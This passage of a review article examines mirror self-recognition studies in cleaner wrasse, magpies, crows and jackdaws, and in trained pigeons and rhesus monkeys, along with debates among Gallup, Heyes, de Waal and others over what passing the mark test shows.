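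The six fish, however, scraped only 22 times between them, and one of them made 14 of those scrapes. Three of the six passed by scraping just once in an hour. The fish always saw the unmarked photograph a day after the marked one, so a fish that had lost interest in pictures would have seemed to tell the two apart. The paper describes all eight fish as never having been marked, but the one in its supplementary film had passed the mirror test two months earlier and had presumably carried an old mark under its skin.

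In *Self-awareness in fish?*, the psychologist Alain Morin (2023) doubted the conclusion for another reason. Ruling out movement matching, he wrote, does not establish that the fish consulted a mental picture of its face, since there could be mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Even if the fish did consult one, he added, this would be one tiny aspect of private self-awareness, the awareness of one's own inner states. Kohda's group accepted the last point to some extent and looked for further aspects. In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues, 2024), wrasses that had passed the mirror test had to decide whether to attack fish slightly larger or smaller than themselves. According to Osaka Metropolitan University, the wrasses checked their own size in the mirror first. Deciding whether to fight is at least a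 different task from scraping off a spot, and showing that the fish have a self-model requires evidence from different tasks.

### Marked before the first mirror

In 2022 Kohda's group also marked nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror, as Gallup had done with his comparison chimpanzees. Unlike the chimpanzees, some of the fish responded, with five scraping their throats within two hours. The nine averaged 0.44 scrapes an hour, against 2.36 for fish that had lived with a mirror. Kohda and colleagues acknowledged that the result could support either side of the dispute. The low rate fits the idea that a fish has to learn what a mirror is, but if learning takes days, the five fish should not have scraped at all. The researchers said they needed to see how unmarked fish behave in their first hours with a mirror.

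The group then examined the timing more closely in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025). They marked nine more fish that had never seen a mirror, uncovered a mirror the next morning and filmed for eight hours a day. Seven fish first attacked the reflection, for between half a minute and 31 minutes (median about nine minutes), then mostly kept away from it for a while. After that, all nine began to approach the mirror, line themselves up with the reflection and gaze at it, sometimes looking back while swimming quickly away. The researchers counted these movements as contingency testing, which lasted between four minutes and two hours 20 minutes (median about 14 minutes). A fish typically made only about ten of these movements.

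Six fish scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, the quickest after about half an hour. Each started scraping only after its last contingency test. The median gap was ten minutes and the longest was 55 minutes. (The paper gives the shortest gap as 15 seconds in one place and two minutes in another.) A seventh fish scraped later.

These timings undercut part of the 2019 account. In that study, the group saw dashing and other odd movements mostly on the third to fifth days and took them for contingency testing. In 2025 the same kinds of movement appeared from the second day after the first scrape, and Sogawa and colleagues now think that the fish were by then exploring how a mirror works. In what looked rather like an experiment, three fish picked up bits of shrimp from the floor, carried them 10 to 25 centimetres up, dropped them next to the mirror and followed them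 down, touching the glass with their mouths.

Sogawa and colleagues argue that a fish could recognise itself so quickly only if it had a sense of self before it saw a mirror, and they think it unlikely that it learned one during the first session. Speed is weak evidence for this. A fish that was only signalling, as Gallup proposes, would not need to recognise itself, so it could also start scraping within the hour, perhaps as soon as it stopped fighting. The order of events is better evidence, because a signalling fish would have no obvious reason to finish testing the reflection before it scraped. But all nine fish carried a mark, so the comparison with unmarked newcomers that the group asked for in 2022 is still missing.

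### Where de Waal puts the fish

De Waal saw some value in the 2019 results. He objected to dividing animals into a few that have self-awareness and many that have none, which he called the "Big Bang" theory. He expected self-awareness to come in layers, like an onion, and thought every animal needs some of it. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will bear its weight. Many animals that fail the mark test also treat their reflection differently from a stranger. In one of his studies, female capuchin monkeys made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as much.

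On this scale de Waal put the wrasse level with macaques and below the apes, because he thought both fish and monkeys needed a mark they could feel. He also saw in the wrasse none of the spontaneous curiosity of chimpanzees, which would stare into his sunglasses with their mouths open and feel their teeth with a finger. Kohda and colleagues replied that nobody should expect this of a fish, which cannot touch the parts of its body that it sees only in a mirror. Their experiments with blue and green marks and with photographs, described above, bear on whether the wrasse needs to feel the mark. If it does not, de Waal loses his main reason for placing it with macaques, though his point about curiosity remains.

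The Osaka group's claims have become much bolder. In 2019, Kohda and colleagues set out three ways to read their results: the scraping is not self-directed and the fish fails the test, the fish passes and is self-aware, or the fish passes but this does not show self-awareness. They took the third view. They thought that if a dolphin's scraping counts as self-directed, a fish's should too, so anyone who doubts that a wrasse is self-aware should also doubt the test for other animals. By 2023 they were crediting the fish with private self-awareness, and in 2025 Kohda and colleagues proposed that the common ancestor of fish, birds and mammals may already have had it. That is a large inference from one species, and they accept that the evidence is also compatible with self-awareness having evolved independently several times.

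### Choosing a mark that matters

If Kohda's group had used only blue or green marks, the cleaner wrasse would have been recorded as another species that fails the mark test. Kohda and colleagues think this has happened to many animals, since nearly all mark tests use a spot that means nothing to the animal. They treat the marmosets with chocolate on their heads as a partial exception. The chocolate mattered to the marmosets, but the experimenters had not first trained them to eat it off parts of their bodies they could see.

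Using a mark that matters to the animal has a drawback, however, because the mark also matters on other bodies. Wrasses routinely look for brown specks on other fish, so one that reacts to a brown speck in a mirror could be recognising itself or seeing a parasite on another fish. The colour experiment does not separate these explanations, because a fish would ignore a blue spot whether it wanted to clean its own throat or tell a companion about a parasite. Gallup's red dye largely avoids this problem, because chimpanzees have no established response to red eyebrows, but an animal can also easily ignore a meaningless mark.

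An experimenter who uses a meaningful mark therefore has to put the same mark on something other than the animal and show that the response goes away. Kohda's group did this with brown spots on the mirror glass, a marked neighbour and a marked photograph of a familiar fish, and no wrasse scraped its throat in any of these tests. The neighbour test used six fish and the photograph test eight, far fewer than the 37 that passed.

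It would also help to know whether a wrasse has to learn that brown specks are parasites. Kohda's fish were all caught in the wild and had presumably eaten thousands of these parasites. Nobody can yet raise the species from egg to adult in a laboratory, so researchers have no wrasses without that experience to test.

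## Magpies and crows: a pass that has been hard to repeat

A second laboratory has tried to repeat the original result for the Eurasian magpie, unlike the one for the cleaner wrasse. The first laboratory reported a pass in 2008, but the second laboratory's birds failed. Magpies are corvids, the family that also includes crows, ravens, jays and jackdaws. Corvids have large brains for their size, and some that hide food remember which other birds were watching, so they were obvious candidates for self-recognition.

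### Two magpies out of five

Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008) studied five hand-raised adult magpies in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*. Each bird first had 250 minutes of mirror sessions, some in an open room and some in a cage with a mirror in one compartment and a grey plate in the other. Gerti, Goldie and Schatzi preferred the mirror side of the cage and soon stopped displaying at the reflection. Gerti and Schatzi also looked behind the mirror and moved back and forth in front of it. Harvey and Lilly tended to avoid the mirror and kept treating the reflection as another magpie.

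For the mark test, the researchers stuck a paper dot eight millimetres wide on the bird's throat, just below the beak. Nobody had measured a magpie's field of view in detail, so they relied on measurements from pigeons, which cannot see that spot. A yellow or red dot stood out against the black throat feathers. A black dot served as the sham mark, since it would feel the same but hardly show. Each bird had two 20-minute sessions in each of four conditions, with a coloured or black dot and a mirror or grey plate. This comes close to the design Heyes had asked for.

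Prior and colleagues calculated what share of each bird's touches to its own body went to the marked area. A bird that becomes excited and preens more everywhere touches the mark more often, but the share does not rise. For Gerti and Goldie, the share was significantly higher with a coloured dot and a mirror than in the other conditions. They usually removed the coloured dot within a few minutes and then stopped touching the spot. Schatzi touched the mark twice, both times with a coloured dot and a mirror, which was too few to count as a pass.

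If each bird had a 5% chance of passing by luck, two or more of the five would do so only about 2% of the time. The statistical test treated every touch as a separate event, but a bird that has started scratching its throat will often carry on. Ten touches may therefore amount to little more than one decision to scratch, which makes luck a more plausible explanation than the 2% suggests. Further sessions with Gerti make luck less plausible, because she touched the mark about five times a session with the mirror and never without it, while she touched the rest of her body at a similar rate either way.

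In *The Thief in the Mirror*, a commentary in the same journal, de Waal (2008) considered the study better controlled than most work on apes and children, which seldom includes sham marks. Prior and colleagues reported that the magpies touched the black dot a few times when the mirror was present, and suspected that the dot showed slightly against the feathers, though de Waal wrote that the birds left it alone.

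They also warned that five birds were too few to estimate what share of magpies can pass. Two passes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%.

### Whether a bird can feel or see a sticker

Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014), in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, followed the magpie procedure closely with nine jackdaws. The birds were very interested in the mirror, and eight spent most of their time on its side of the box when they had a choice. In the mark test, three jackdaws touched a coloured sticker when facing the mirror, for a total of nine touches, and four did so when facing plain cardboard, for a total of 12. None touched a black sticker in either condition.

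One jackdaw, Orange, touched its sticker only once during the test, in front of the mirror, and the sticker came off. The results from the other eight birds make this look like an accident, but a researcher who had tested only Orange might have taken it for a hint of self-recognition.

Soler and colleagues suggested that the jackdaws could feel the stickers, especially when they bristled or shook their feathers, but their data support this only weakly. A black sticker should feel the same as a coloured one, yet a jackdaw called Blue-Blue touched coloured stickers 14 times and black ones never. Blue-Blue may have seen the coloured stickers directly, which Soler and colleagues also considered. They also argued that wearing a sticker made the birds bristle and shake more, but this difference was significant only with the mirror, and not without it, when touch would have been the only cue.

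*Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* reports that zebra finches pulled off small stickers under the beak within seconds, so the researchers switched to paint for that species.

The magpies' stickers may also have been heavier than the 2008 paper reports. Prior and colleagues gave the weight as 16 micrograms. Soler and colleagues found this surprisingly low, since their own smaller stickers weighed about 150 times as much. A dot the size of the magpies' stickers, cut from ordinary office paper, would weigh about four milligrams, so the published figure is probably a misprint. The magpies' stickers also had double-sided tape underneath. According to Soler and colleagues, some of the published videos show the sticker beyond the beak or off to one side, where a magpie might have seen it directly.

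Gerti and Goldie hardly ever touched a coloured sticker without a mirror, so touch or direct sight alone cannot explain their results. A more serious possibility, which de Waal later raised about the wrasse, is that an animal responds to a faint sensation combined with the sight of a spot in the mirror. *Carrion Crows (Corvus corone corone) Fail the Mirror Mark Test Yet Again* (Brecht, Müller and Nieder, 2020) cites a similar argument that chimpanzees lose interest in a mark once they have found it harmless, but the magpies kept removing theirs, perhaps because they could feel them. Prior and colleagues instead attributed the magpies' persistence to feathers mattering much more to a bird than a patch of hair does to a chimpanzee. Birds spend about a quarter of their resting time preening.

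Soler and colleagues recommended painting the mark with something like correction fluid, separating the feathers once it had dried, and using the clear solvent alone as the sham mark. They wanted someone to repeat the 2008 study with more birds and a better method, but did not claim that its result was false.

### Eight more magpies

Soler and colleagues published a close replication in 2020, which Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022) summarize in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*. Soler's team gave eight wild-caught adult magpies 270 minutes with a mirror and marked their throats with yellow or red stickers. None passed. As in the 2008 study, the magpies paid more attention to the mirror than to a plain board and displayed and preened more in front of it. But they touched the mark mostly in front of the board.

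If two in five magpies could pass, all eight in the replication would fail only about 2% of the time. If one in ten could, all eight would fail about 43% of the time. The replication is therefore good evidence that passing is not common among magpies, at least under these conditions, but weak evidence that no magpie can pass. It also provides little direct evidence about Gerti and Goldie, since nobody retested them. It does make it more likely that they passed by chance, because it showed that magpies wearing stickers sometimes touch their throats without help from a mirror. If only a few birds are tested and they touch their throats often, one or two may happen to do so mostly in the condition that counts as a pass.

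People who trust the 2008 result can point to differences between the studies. Hand-raised magpies are used to being handled, but wild-caught ones may find it stressful. Vanhooland and colleagues note that stressed birds sometimes preen more, which would lead them to touch the mark by accident. Soler's group also used stickers again, which kept the replication close to the original but didn't fix the problem they had identified in 2014. If a magpie can feel a sticker, it may touch it with or without a mirror, which could hide a real effect of the mirror. Testing hand-raised magpies with painted marks would address both points.

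Replications are also easy to miscount. In FORRT's online atlas of replications, the entry *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* lists two failures to replicate the 2008 paper. They appear to be the same study, listed once from the journal and once from a copy in a public archive.

### House crows and the pattern across species

Indian house crows have the highest reported pass rate among corvids. Buniyaadi, Taufique and Kumar reported in 2020 that four of six passed after only two hours with a mirror. These crows were wild-caught and lived alone, so if the result is right, corvids do not need to be hand-reared to pass. The researchers put stickers on the crows' throats and did not check how they responded to a mark they could see directly.

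*Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* reports that none of five house crows touched the mark or explored their own bodies more in front of the mirror. Like the birds in the positive report, they were wild-caught, lived alone and were marked with stickers, but they had twice as much time with the mirror beforehand. The researchers ran most of these tests in 2014, before the positive report, so they were not trying to repeat it and did not match its procedure. The two results conflict, and no obvious difference between the groups explains why.

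The table gives the corvid mark tests that Vanhooland and colleagues list, including their own.

| Species | Birds tested | Passed | Type of mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasian magpie (2008) | 5 | 2 | Sticker |
| Eurasian magpie (2020) | 8 | 0 | Sticker |
| House crow (2020) | 6 | 4 | Sticker |
| House crow (2021) | 5 | 0 | Sticker |
| Jackdaw | 9 | 0 | Sticker |
| Clark's nutcracker | 10 | 1 | Sticker |
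| California scrub jay | 7 | 0 | Sticker |
| Hooded crow | 6 | 0 | Square of newsprint |
| Carrion and hooded crow | 7 | 0 | Food colouring |
| Carrion crow | 12 | 0 | Liquid chalk |
| Common raven | 10 | 0 | Food colouring |
| Azure-winged magpie (juveniles) | 7 | 0 | Vegetable powder |
| Azure-winged magpie (adults) | 6 | 0 | Food colouring |

Seven of the 98 birds passed, all of them marked with stickers. None of the 42 birds marked with a liquid or powder passed. We would expect this if passing depended partly on feeling the mark. But nobody in these studies used a liquid or powder on a Eurasian magpie or a house crow, so the pattern may equally reflect differences between species. Even the nutcracker's pass is doubtful, because Brecht and colleagues describe the nutcrackers as failing with an ordinary mirror, although some touched the mark more in front of a blurred one.

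### Checking the reflection without finding the mark

Several corvids seem to notice that the reflection follows their movements, yet do not use it to find a mark. *Crows (Corvus corone ssp.) check contingency in a mirror* (Vanhooland, Bugnyar and Massen, 2020) reported this in carrion and hooded crows. The crows investigated the mirror at once and stayed interested in it, without first threatening or courting their reflections. Some tested whether the reflection moved with them, which is called contingency testing. None touched the mark in the mark test, and the researchers ruled out a lack of interest in the mirror or the mark as the reason.

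To find the mark, a crow must treat a spot on the image as a spot on its own throat, which it has never seen directly. It can know that the image moves when it moves without making this connection. A shadow also moves with the animal that casts it, but a stain on the ground under the shadow is not a stain on the animal.

The jackdaws also showed contingency testing without passing the mark test, and the counts for them are more detailed. All nine showed contingency testing at least once, for example by swaying from side to side or slowly opening their beaks. Soler and colleagues never saw the beak movement in front of cardboard or between two jackdaws. During the mark test, Blue-Blue made such movements at the mirror more than 100 times an hour, but touched its coloured stickers six times with the mirror and eight times without it.

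The strength of this evidence depends on whether the movements really were tests of the mirror. A bird's eyes are on the sides of its head, so it often turns its head just to look at something, and counting head turns in front of a mirror may overstate contingency testing. Brecht and colleagues, who used the 2008 magpie study's definition of contingency testing, saw none in their carrion crows. The ravens and azure-winged magpies that Vanhooland and colleagues tested in 2022 played a sort of peekaboo at the mirror, but did not do it repeatedly as chimpanzees and dolphins do. The researchers thought this might mean that the birds understood the mirror less well.

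Brecht and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether crows respond to the mark. They gave 12 hand-raised carrion crows roughly 64 hours with a mirror, then marked their throats with yellow liquid chalk. Three crows touched the marked area, seven times in all, but none did so significantly more with both the mark and the mirror than in the control conditions. One crow, Walt, made four of the five touches that occurred with both. He made all four in one session, while also preening other parts of his body, and none in the next session.

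Six months later, the researchers put the chalk on the crows' wings, where the birds could see it, and seven of the 12 touched it more than a sham mark. Those seven crows' failures on the mirror test are more informative than the others', because these birds did respond to a mark they could see without a mirror.

In their 2022 study of ravens and azure-winged magpies, Vanhooland and colleagues tried to reduce the birds' stress. They trained the birds to let a person touch them with a brush, and marked them with food colouring mixed with glycerine. When the birds could see a mark directly, they typically reacted within about half a minute. None of them touched a mark that was visible only in the mirror.

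The ravens nevertheless spent longer in front of the mirror with a coloured mark than with a sham one, apparently because they noticed a change in the reflection. Either the image no longer matched what a raven expected itself to look like, or a familiar "other raven" suddenly had a red patch. Time spent looking cannot distinguish these explanations, and someone who scored only touches to the mark would have missed that the ravens responded differently to the two marks.

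Some corvids also use mirrors in ways that do not involve their own bodies. New Caledonian crows learned to find hidden food from its reflection, though Brecht and colleagues point out that the crows may simply have learned that searching where the food appeared was rewarded. California scrub jays move their hidden food if another jay watched them hide it, but they did not do so after hiding it in front of a mirror. They may have recognised themselves or seen the reflection as a jay too busy hiding its own food to be a threat.

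Brecht and colleagues think carrion crows might pass the mark test if trained to connect what they see in a mirror with what they feel on their bodies, as other researchers have trained macaques to do.

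## Pigeons and monkeys trained to pass

Researchers have been training animals to pass the mark test since 1981, when Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner published *"Self-Awareness" in the Pigeon* in *Science*. They wanted to discredit the test. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist, was a leading behaviourist, meaning he tried to explain what animals do without referring to inner things such as a self-concept.

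The three suspected that a chimpanzee passes the mark test because it has separately learned to touch spots on its body and to find things with a mirror. They taught pigeons both skills, then gave the birds a mark test without training them on it. If the pigeons passed, a pass would not by itself be evidence of a self-concept.

### Three birds and a bib

Epstein and Koerner (1986), in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, describe how three ordinary adult pigeons spent about ten days in training. In the first stage, without a mirror, the researchers stuck blue dots, one at a time, on parts of each pigeon's body that it could see. They rewarded it with food after an unpredictable number of pecks at the dots, which tends to keep an animal pecking even when the food stops. By the end of this stage, each pigeon would look over its body, find the dot and peck it, which pigeons do not ordinarily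 do.

The researchers then put a mirror in the chamber and rewarded pecks at blue dots on the walls and floor. Next they flashed each dot briefly and rewarded the pigeon for pecking the place where it had been. Finally, they flashed a dot only while the pigeon was facing the mirror. To get food, the pigeon had to turn away from the reflection and peck the spot on the wall or floor where the dot had flashed. The birds spent less than 15 hours with the mirror in total, and during that time they never saw a dot on their own bodies.

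For the test, the researchers stuck a blue dot on each pigeon's breast and put a white bib around its neck. A pigeon standing upright could just see the dot in the mirror, below the edge of the bib. If it lowered its head to look directly, the bib dropped over the dot. None of the pigeons pecked at the dot during three minutes without the mirror, so they apparently could not see or feel it.

When the researchers uncovered the mirror, each pigeon walked up to it and within seconds began to bob and peck at the part of the bib that hid the dot. Three observers scored the videotapes and counted 29 such pecks in three minutes across all three birds. The pigeons got no food for this, and they ignored the places on the walls and floor where dots used to appear.

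Epstein and Koerner note that this is more than ten times the rate of Gallup's chimpanzees. The comparison means little, because nobody had fed the chimpanzees for touching red spots. The check that the mirror wasn't just exciting the birds was also weak. Only one pigeon wore the bib without a dot, and it did not peck at the bib during five minutes with the mirror covered or five with it uncovered.

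Gallup cited a 1982 conference talk by Gelhard, Wohlman and Thompson as a failure to replicate. They had only two pigeons and gave up on one after nearly a year, which shows that the training can be hard, not that trained pigeons fail. In an unpublished 1984 manuscript, C. D. Cheney of Utah State University reported that all four of his pigeons passed. According to Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014), however, several teams could not repeat the 1981 result, and some people attributed that result to wishful thinking.

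Uchino and Watanabe (2014), in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited*, removed much of this doubt. They trained two pigeons extensively in both skills, using the same response (pecking) and the same reward (food) for each. Both birds then combined the skills without further training and passed the mark test. Two birds are a small sample, but one good example is enough to show that a trained pigeon can pass.

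Uchino and Watanabe concluded that pigeons show mirror self-recognition after suitable training, although Nautilus reports that they did not claim the birds were self-aware. Güntürkün, who had worked on the magpie study, praised the experiment. De Waal, who had called the 1981 study "one of the greatest travesties in behavioral science", compared the new one to teaching a bear to dance. He objected that pigeons need enormous effort to do what apes and elephants do spontaneously the first time they are marked. The elephant evidence comes from one animal, Happy.

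### What a trained pass proves

Trained pigeons pass the mirror test, but this shows that an animal can pass without a self-concept only if pigeons have none, and nobody tested that assumption. Someone who thinks pigeons have some sense of self can accept the experiment and reject the conclusion. Epstein and Koerner expected nobody to make this objection, partly because it is awkward to see a foot-high bird without arms as a person. Their better reason was that a pigeon that passes shows only one of the many behaviours from which people infer a self.

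Even if we accept the premise, the argument does not establish how chimpanzees pass. A student can get full marks on a history exam by memorising the answers, but that is not evidence that everyone with full marks did so. Epstein accepted this limit, writing that simulations provide only "plausibility proofs", which show that an explanation could be right, and that the history responsible for a pigeon's behaviour need not be responsible for the same behaviour in a chimpanzee.

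Epstein and Koerner did, however, offer an account of how a chimpanzee might learn the two skills without a teacher. A chimpanzee that happened to pick its teeth while looking at a mirror would see the reflected hand move and feel the food come loose. It would come to rely on the reflection because it helped with aiming. They predicted that a close study of videotapes would show chimpanzees learning in this way. They also said that a chimpanzee or child that passed while lacking one of the two skills would count against their account.

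Gallup and his colleagues had evidence that a chimpanzee's history matters. Wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks 13.5 times as often as chimpanzees raised alone in a laboratory. In a related study, three chimpanzees raised in isolation showed no signs of self-recognition. Two of them then lived together for three months and showed signs of it when retested, while the third stayed alone and did not. Gallup took this as support for the idea that a sense of self develops through interacting with others. Epstein and Koerner thought that isolated animals might instead be too anxious to learn how a mirror works.

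Monkeys are harder to explain with the two-skills account, because they seem to have both skills already. Rhesus monkeys investigate marks they can see directly, and a macaque that sees a person's reflection will turn round to face the person. If passing requires only these two skills, monkeys ought to pass. Epstein, Lanza and Skinner suggested that monkeys move too quickly to notice how their movements match the reflection. Or the way monkeys normally use mirrors may be too crude. Turning to face a person takes much less precision than putting a finger on a particular spot, which a team in Shanghai later trained monkeys to do.

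### Monkeys and the laser

In 2015, Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and their colleagues published their first attempt to train monkeys to pass the mirror test. They sat each rhesus monkey in a chair facing a mirror, with its head fixed in place, and shone a laser on its face, strong enough to irritate the skin. The monkey got food when it touched the spot. *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, a commentary by Liu, Liu and Huang (2017), reports that the training took 12 to 38 days and that the monkeys ended up touching the spot as much as 95% of the time. They kept doing so without the irritation or the food.

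Scientific American's *Monkeys Seem to Recognize Their Reflections* reports that five of the seven monkeys then passed a version of Gallup's test with an odourless mark. The researchers also checked whether the monkeys had merely learned to touch their own faces whenever they saw a monkey with a spot. Engelking's *Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in a Mirror* describes how they put a trained monkey in a cage with an untrained one that had a mark. The trained monkey rubbed and licked the other monkey's mark and left its own face alone.

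In their 2015 review, Anderson and Gallup called the result "a trained simulation of self-recognition". They compared the monkeys to someone who learns the answers to an intelligence test and scores higher without becoming more intelligent. They also likened the training to programming a robot to make the right movements in front of a mirror. One could say something similar about a language model fine-tuned to claim its own texts.

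Anderson and Gallup objected mainly to what the monkeys knew before the test. Gallup thought an animal must not know about, see or feel the mark before looking in the mirror, but Chang's monkeys had earned food for touching spots on their faces in thousands of trials. Anderson and Gallup also thought the dye in the team's videos looked fresh, so the monkeys might have felt it or seen it without the mirror.

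Anderson and Gallup also noted that the monkeys touched laser spots on the cage wall just as they touched spots on visible parts of their bodies. They concluded that the monkeys were treating their bodies as part of the environment. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a monkey that knew which spots were on its own body would also touch the ones on the wall if touching spots had brought it food. The behaviour fits both the simulation account and genuine self-recognition.

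### Training without the face

In *Mirror Self-Recognition in Monkeys*, a 2017 abstract for a conference in Lyon, Gong acknowledged that training on the face had left it unclear whether the monkeys were showing only a conditioned response. Gong's team therefore dropped all training on the face or body for its second study, published in 2017. Each monkey sat in front of a mirror with its head fixed while the researchers shone a harmless laser pointer on a board beside the monkey. It could see the spot only in the mirror, and it got food for touching the spot accurately. Liu, Liu and Huang report that the monkeys reached a 100% success rate after two to four weeks.

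*Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (2017), from the Institute of Neuroscience, reports that all three trained monkeys touched the spot when the researchers moved it to their faces. The monkeys also passed the standard dye test, both in the chair and in their home cages. Similarly, the pigeons had learned to find dots on the walls and floor before they found one on themselves. Unlike the pigeons, the monkeys did not need to learn to touch their own bodies, since monkeys groom themselves anyway.

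The 2017 study addresses the objection that the monkeys had earned food for touching their faces, but it does not show that they took the face in the mirror to be their own. A monkey could succeed with a simpler rule, by moving its hand until the hand in the mirror reached the spot. This works equally well on a board and on a face. The monkey would have to treat the reflected hand as its own, but it would not need to know whose face it was touching.

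A study of a single Japanese macaque, *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, went further in removing rewards. Researchers seated her in front of a full-length mirror for two weeks, touched her gently and moved her limbs for her. They gave her a little food to keep her calm but never rewarded her for touching herself. She then repeatedly touched laser spots on her body that she could see only in the mirror, and groomed areas that she could see only there. Without such rewards, the simulation objection has less force, but the study tested only one animal.

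### Inspection that nobody taught

In their home cages, the trained Shanghai monkeys used mirrors to look at parts of their bodies they could not normally see, including their genitals. This was the strongest evidence that they recognised themselves, because there was no spot to touch and the rule about moving a hand towards a spot does not explain the behaviour. Gallup had designed the mark test to check his interpretation of similar behaviour in chimpanzees, so it would be hard for him to dismiss it as irrelevant.

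In one experiment from the 2017 study, which Liu, Liu and Huang describe, the researchers put a trained and an untrained monkey in a cage divided by either a glass panel or a mirror. Through the glass, the monkeys interacted socially. With the mirror in place, only the trained monkey touched itself in response to what it saw. Trained monkeys also inspected themselves at the mirror more than untrained ones did, whether or not the researchers counted looks at the genitals.

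Before the 2017 study, Anderson and Gallup denied that the monkeys in the first study had behaved comparably to chimpanzees. They described the filmed behaviour as simple and stereotyped, mostly checking the body and pulling hair, whereas chimpanzees keep finding new things to investigate. They also argued that stable self-recognition should survive a period without a mirror. If the trained monkeys went back to threatening their reflections after a break, as other rhesus monkeys do, the case for self-recognition would be much weaker.

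Two researchers who had not worked on the 2017 study thought its monkeys had gone beyond their training. In Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware*, Annika Paukner of the US National Institutes of Health called the study the most convincing paper she had seen on the question. She and Abigail Rajala, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, were more impressed that the monkeys inspected their faces on their own time than that they touched the spots. Paukner suggested that extra training may have taught the monkeys how a mirror works instead of only how to find a spot. Most researchers stop when an animal reaches 100% accuracy, but Gong's team continued for about two more weeks.

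Rajala's own work makes it harder to credit the inspection to training. The monkeys with head implants in her 2010 study also used mirrors to look at their genitals, yet they failed the ordinary mark test. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* attributes such behaviour to the monkeys learning that the reflection moves when they move. Her laboratory puts mirrors in the cages when the monkeys are infants. But living with a mirror is not enough for every monkey. Gallup told Scientific American that he raised two macaques with a mirror for 15 years and that they never seemed to realise they were looking at themselves.

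Similar results have led people to opposite conclusions. Epstein and his colleagues concluded from the trained pigeons that something was wrong with the test, whereas Gong concluded from the trained monkeys that they had always had the neural "hardware" for self-recognition and had lacked only the "software". There is some reason to treat the cases differently, because the monkeys went beyond their training at the mirror, while the pigeons did only what one would expect from combining their two lessons. But nobody seems to have reported giving the pigeons a comparable opportunity to inspect themselves, and a bird that can already see most of its body might have little reason to use a mirror for that.

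Paukner's interpretation was more modest than Gong's. She thought the monkeys' understanding of mirrors had changed, but was not sure that their sense of themselves had. If she is right, the training did not create a self-concept, and the earlier failures were poor evidence that monkeys lack one. It would still be unclear how much of a sense of self the monkeys had before the training.

Anderson and Gallup proposed a test of whether trained monkeys have a real sense of self, based on a 1985 experiment by Menzel and colleagues. In that experiment, a chimpanzee or monkey had to reach behind a barrier for hidden food, guided only by the reflection of its own hand. The chimpanzees succeeded easily, but the rhesus monkeys failed and threatened the hand as if it belonged to another monkey. Anderson and Gallup predicted that monkeys with such a sense should solve the task easily, or at least much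 faster than untrained macaques. This was a reasonable test for the 2015 monkeys, which had learned to touch their faces, but it would be less informative for the 2017 monkeys, which were trained to reach for things they could see only in a mirror.

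## What passing requires: contingency, a body image or a self-concept

The trained pigeons and monkeys raise the question of what an animal needs in order to pass. Gallup's answer was a self-concept. Written out step by step, his inference is:

1. The animal uses its reflection to find a mark on its own body.
2. So it takes the reflection to be an image of itself.
3. So it has a self-concept.
4. So it can reason about what others think and feel.

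An observer can count touches to test the first step, but each later inference adds an assumption. In 1994 Heyes disputed the first step and, separately, the inference that passing animals have a self-concept. Gallup and his colleagues defended the first step but, as Heyes complained, left the rest to future research.

### Whether the animal finds the mark

If chimpanzees touch their marks by accident while recovering from an anaesthetic, as Heyes suggested, most of them should touch their marks more in the second half-hour than in the first. Robert Mitchell, a psychologist at Eastern Kentucky University, and Gallup's co-author James Anderson checked this in *Primate theory of mind is a Turing test* (1998). They took the two studies whose averages Heyes had cited and separated the chimpanzees that passed from those that failed. In the study by Povinelli and colleagues, the ten that passed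 touched their marks 11.2 times on average with the mirror and 1.6 times without it. Of the 20 that failed, 18 never touched their marks with the mirror present, although 12 had touched them without it. The one chimpanzee that passed in Swartz and Evans's study did so on all three of her tests.

Sorting the animals by result guarantees some gap, because an animal passes only if it touches the marks more with the mirror. But sorting cannot explain why most of the animals touched their marks less, or not at all, in the second half-hour. Heyes could say that the mirror distracted them, as she said of Gallup's comparison chimpanzees. She would then have to attribute a third of the animals' results to the anaesthetic and the rest to distraction. *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors* reports further analyses that contradict her predictions. Some chimpanzees therefore probably use the mirror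 to find the mark.

An animal might find the mark on its body without recognising the reflection as its own. The philosopher Boyle points out in *Mirror Self-Recognition and Self-Identification* that it might take the reflection for a marked stranger and check whether it has a mark too. It therefore matters that the wrasses did not scrape their throats beside a marked neighbour, and that the trained monkey left its own face alone when its cage-mate had a mark.

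### Heyes: telling one's own body from everything else

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, argues that even a perfect pass would not show that the animal has a self-concept. She prefers to call the ability "mirror-guided body inspection". To inspect itself in a mirror, an animal must distinguish sensations caused by its own body from those that come from elsewhere. Heyes loosely calls this ability a "body concept", and notes that an animal needs the same ability to walk around without bumping into things. An animal with a body concept can learn that what it sees in the mirror goes with what it feels. Heyes had written in 1996 that the animal could use this information without thinking about why the information is there.

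Similarly, a person steering a cursor moves her hand and watches an arrow move elsewhere, without thinking that the arrow is her.

Mitchell and Anderson replied that if distinguishing one's own bodily feedback from other input were enough, every animal that can see should pass. Human infants can do this by five months, but show no sign of recognising themselves until 10 to 19 months later. Monkeys are harder for Heyes to explain. They can steer cursors, and de Waal notes that macaques can tell a cursor they control from one that moves by itself. They can also use mirrors to find food. Boyle describes experiments by Shoji Itakura in which Japanese macaques learned to guide their hands by a mirror, for example to press lit keys in the right order, but still failed tests of self-recognition.

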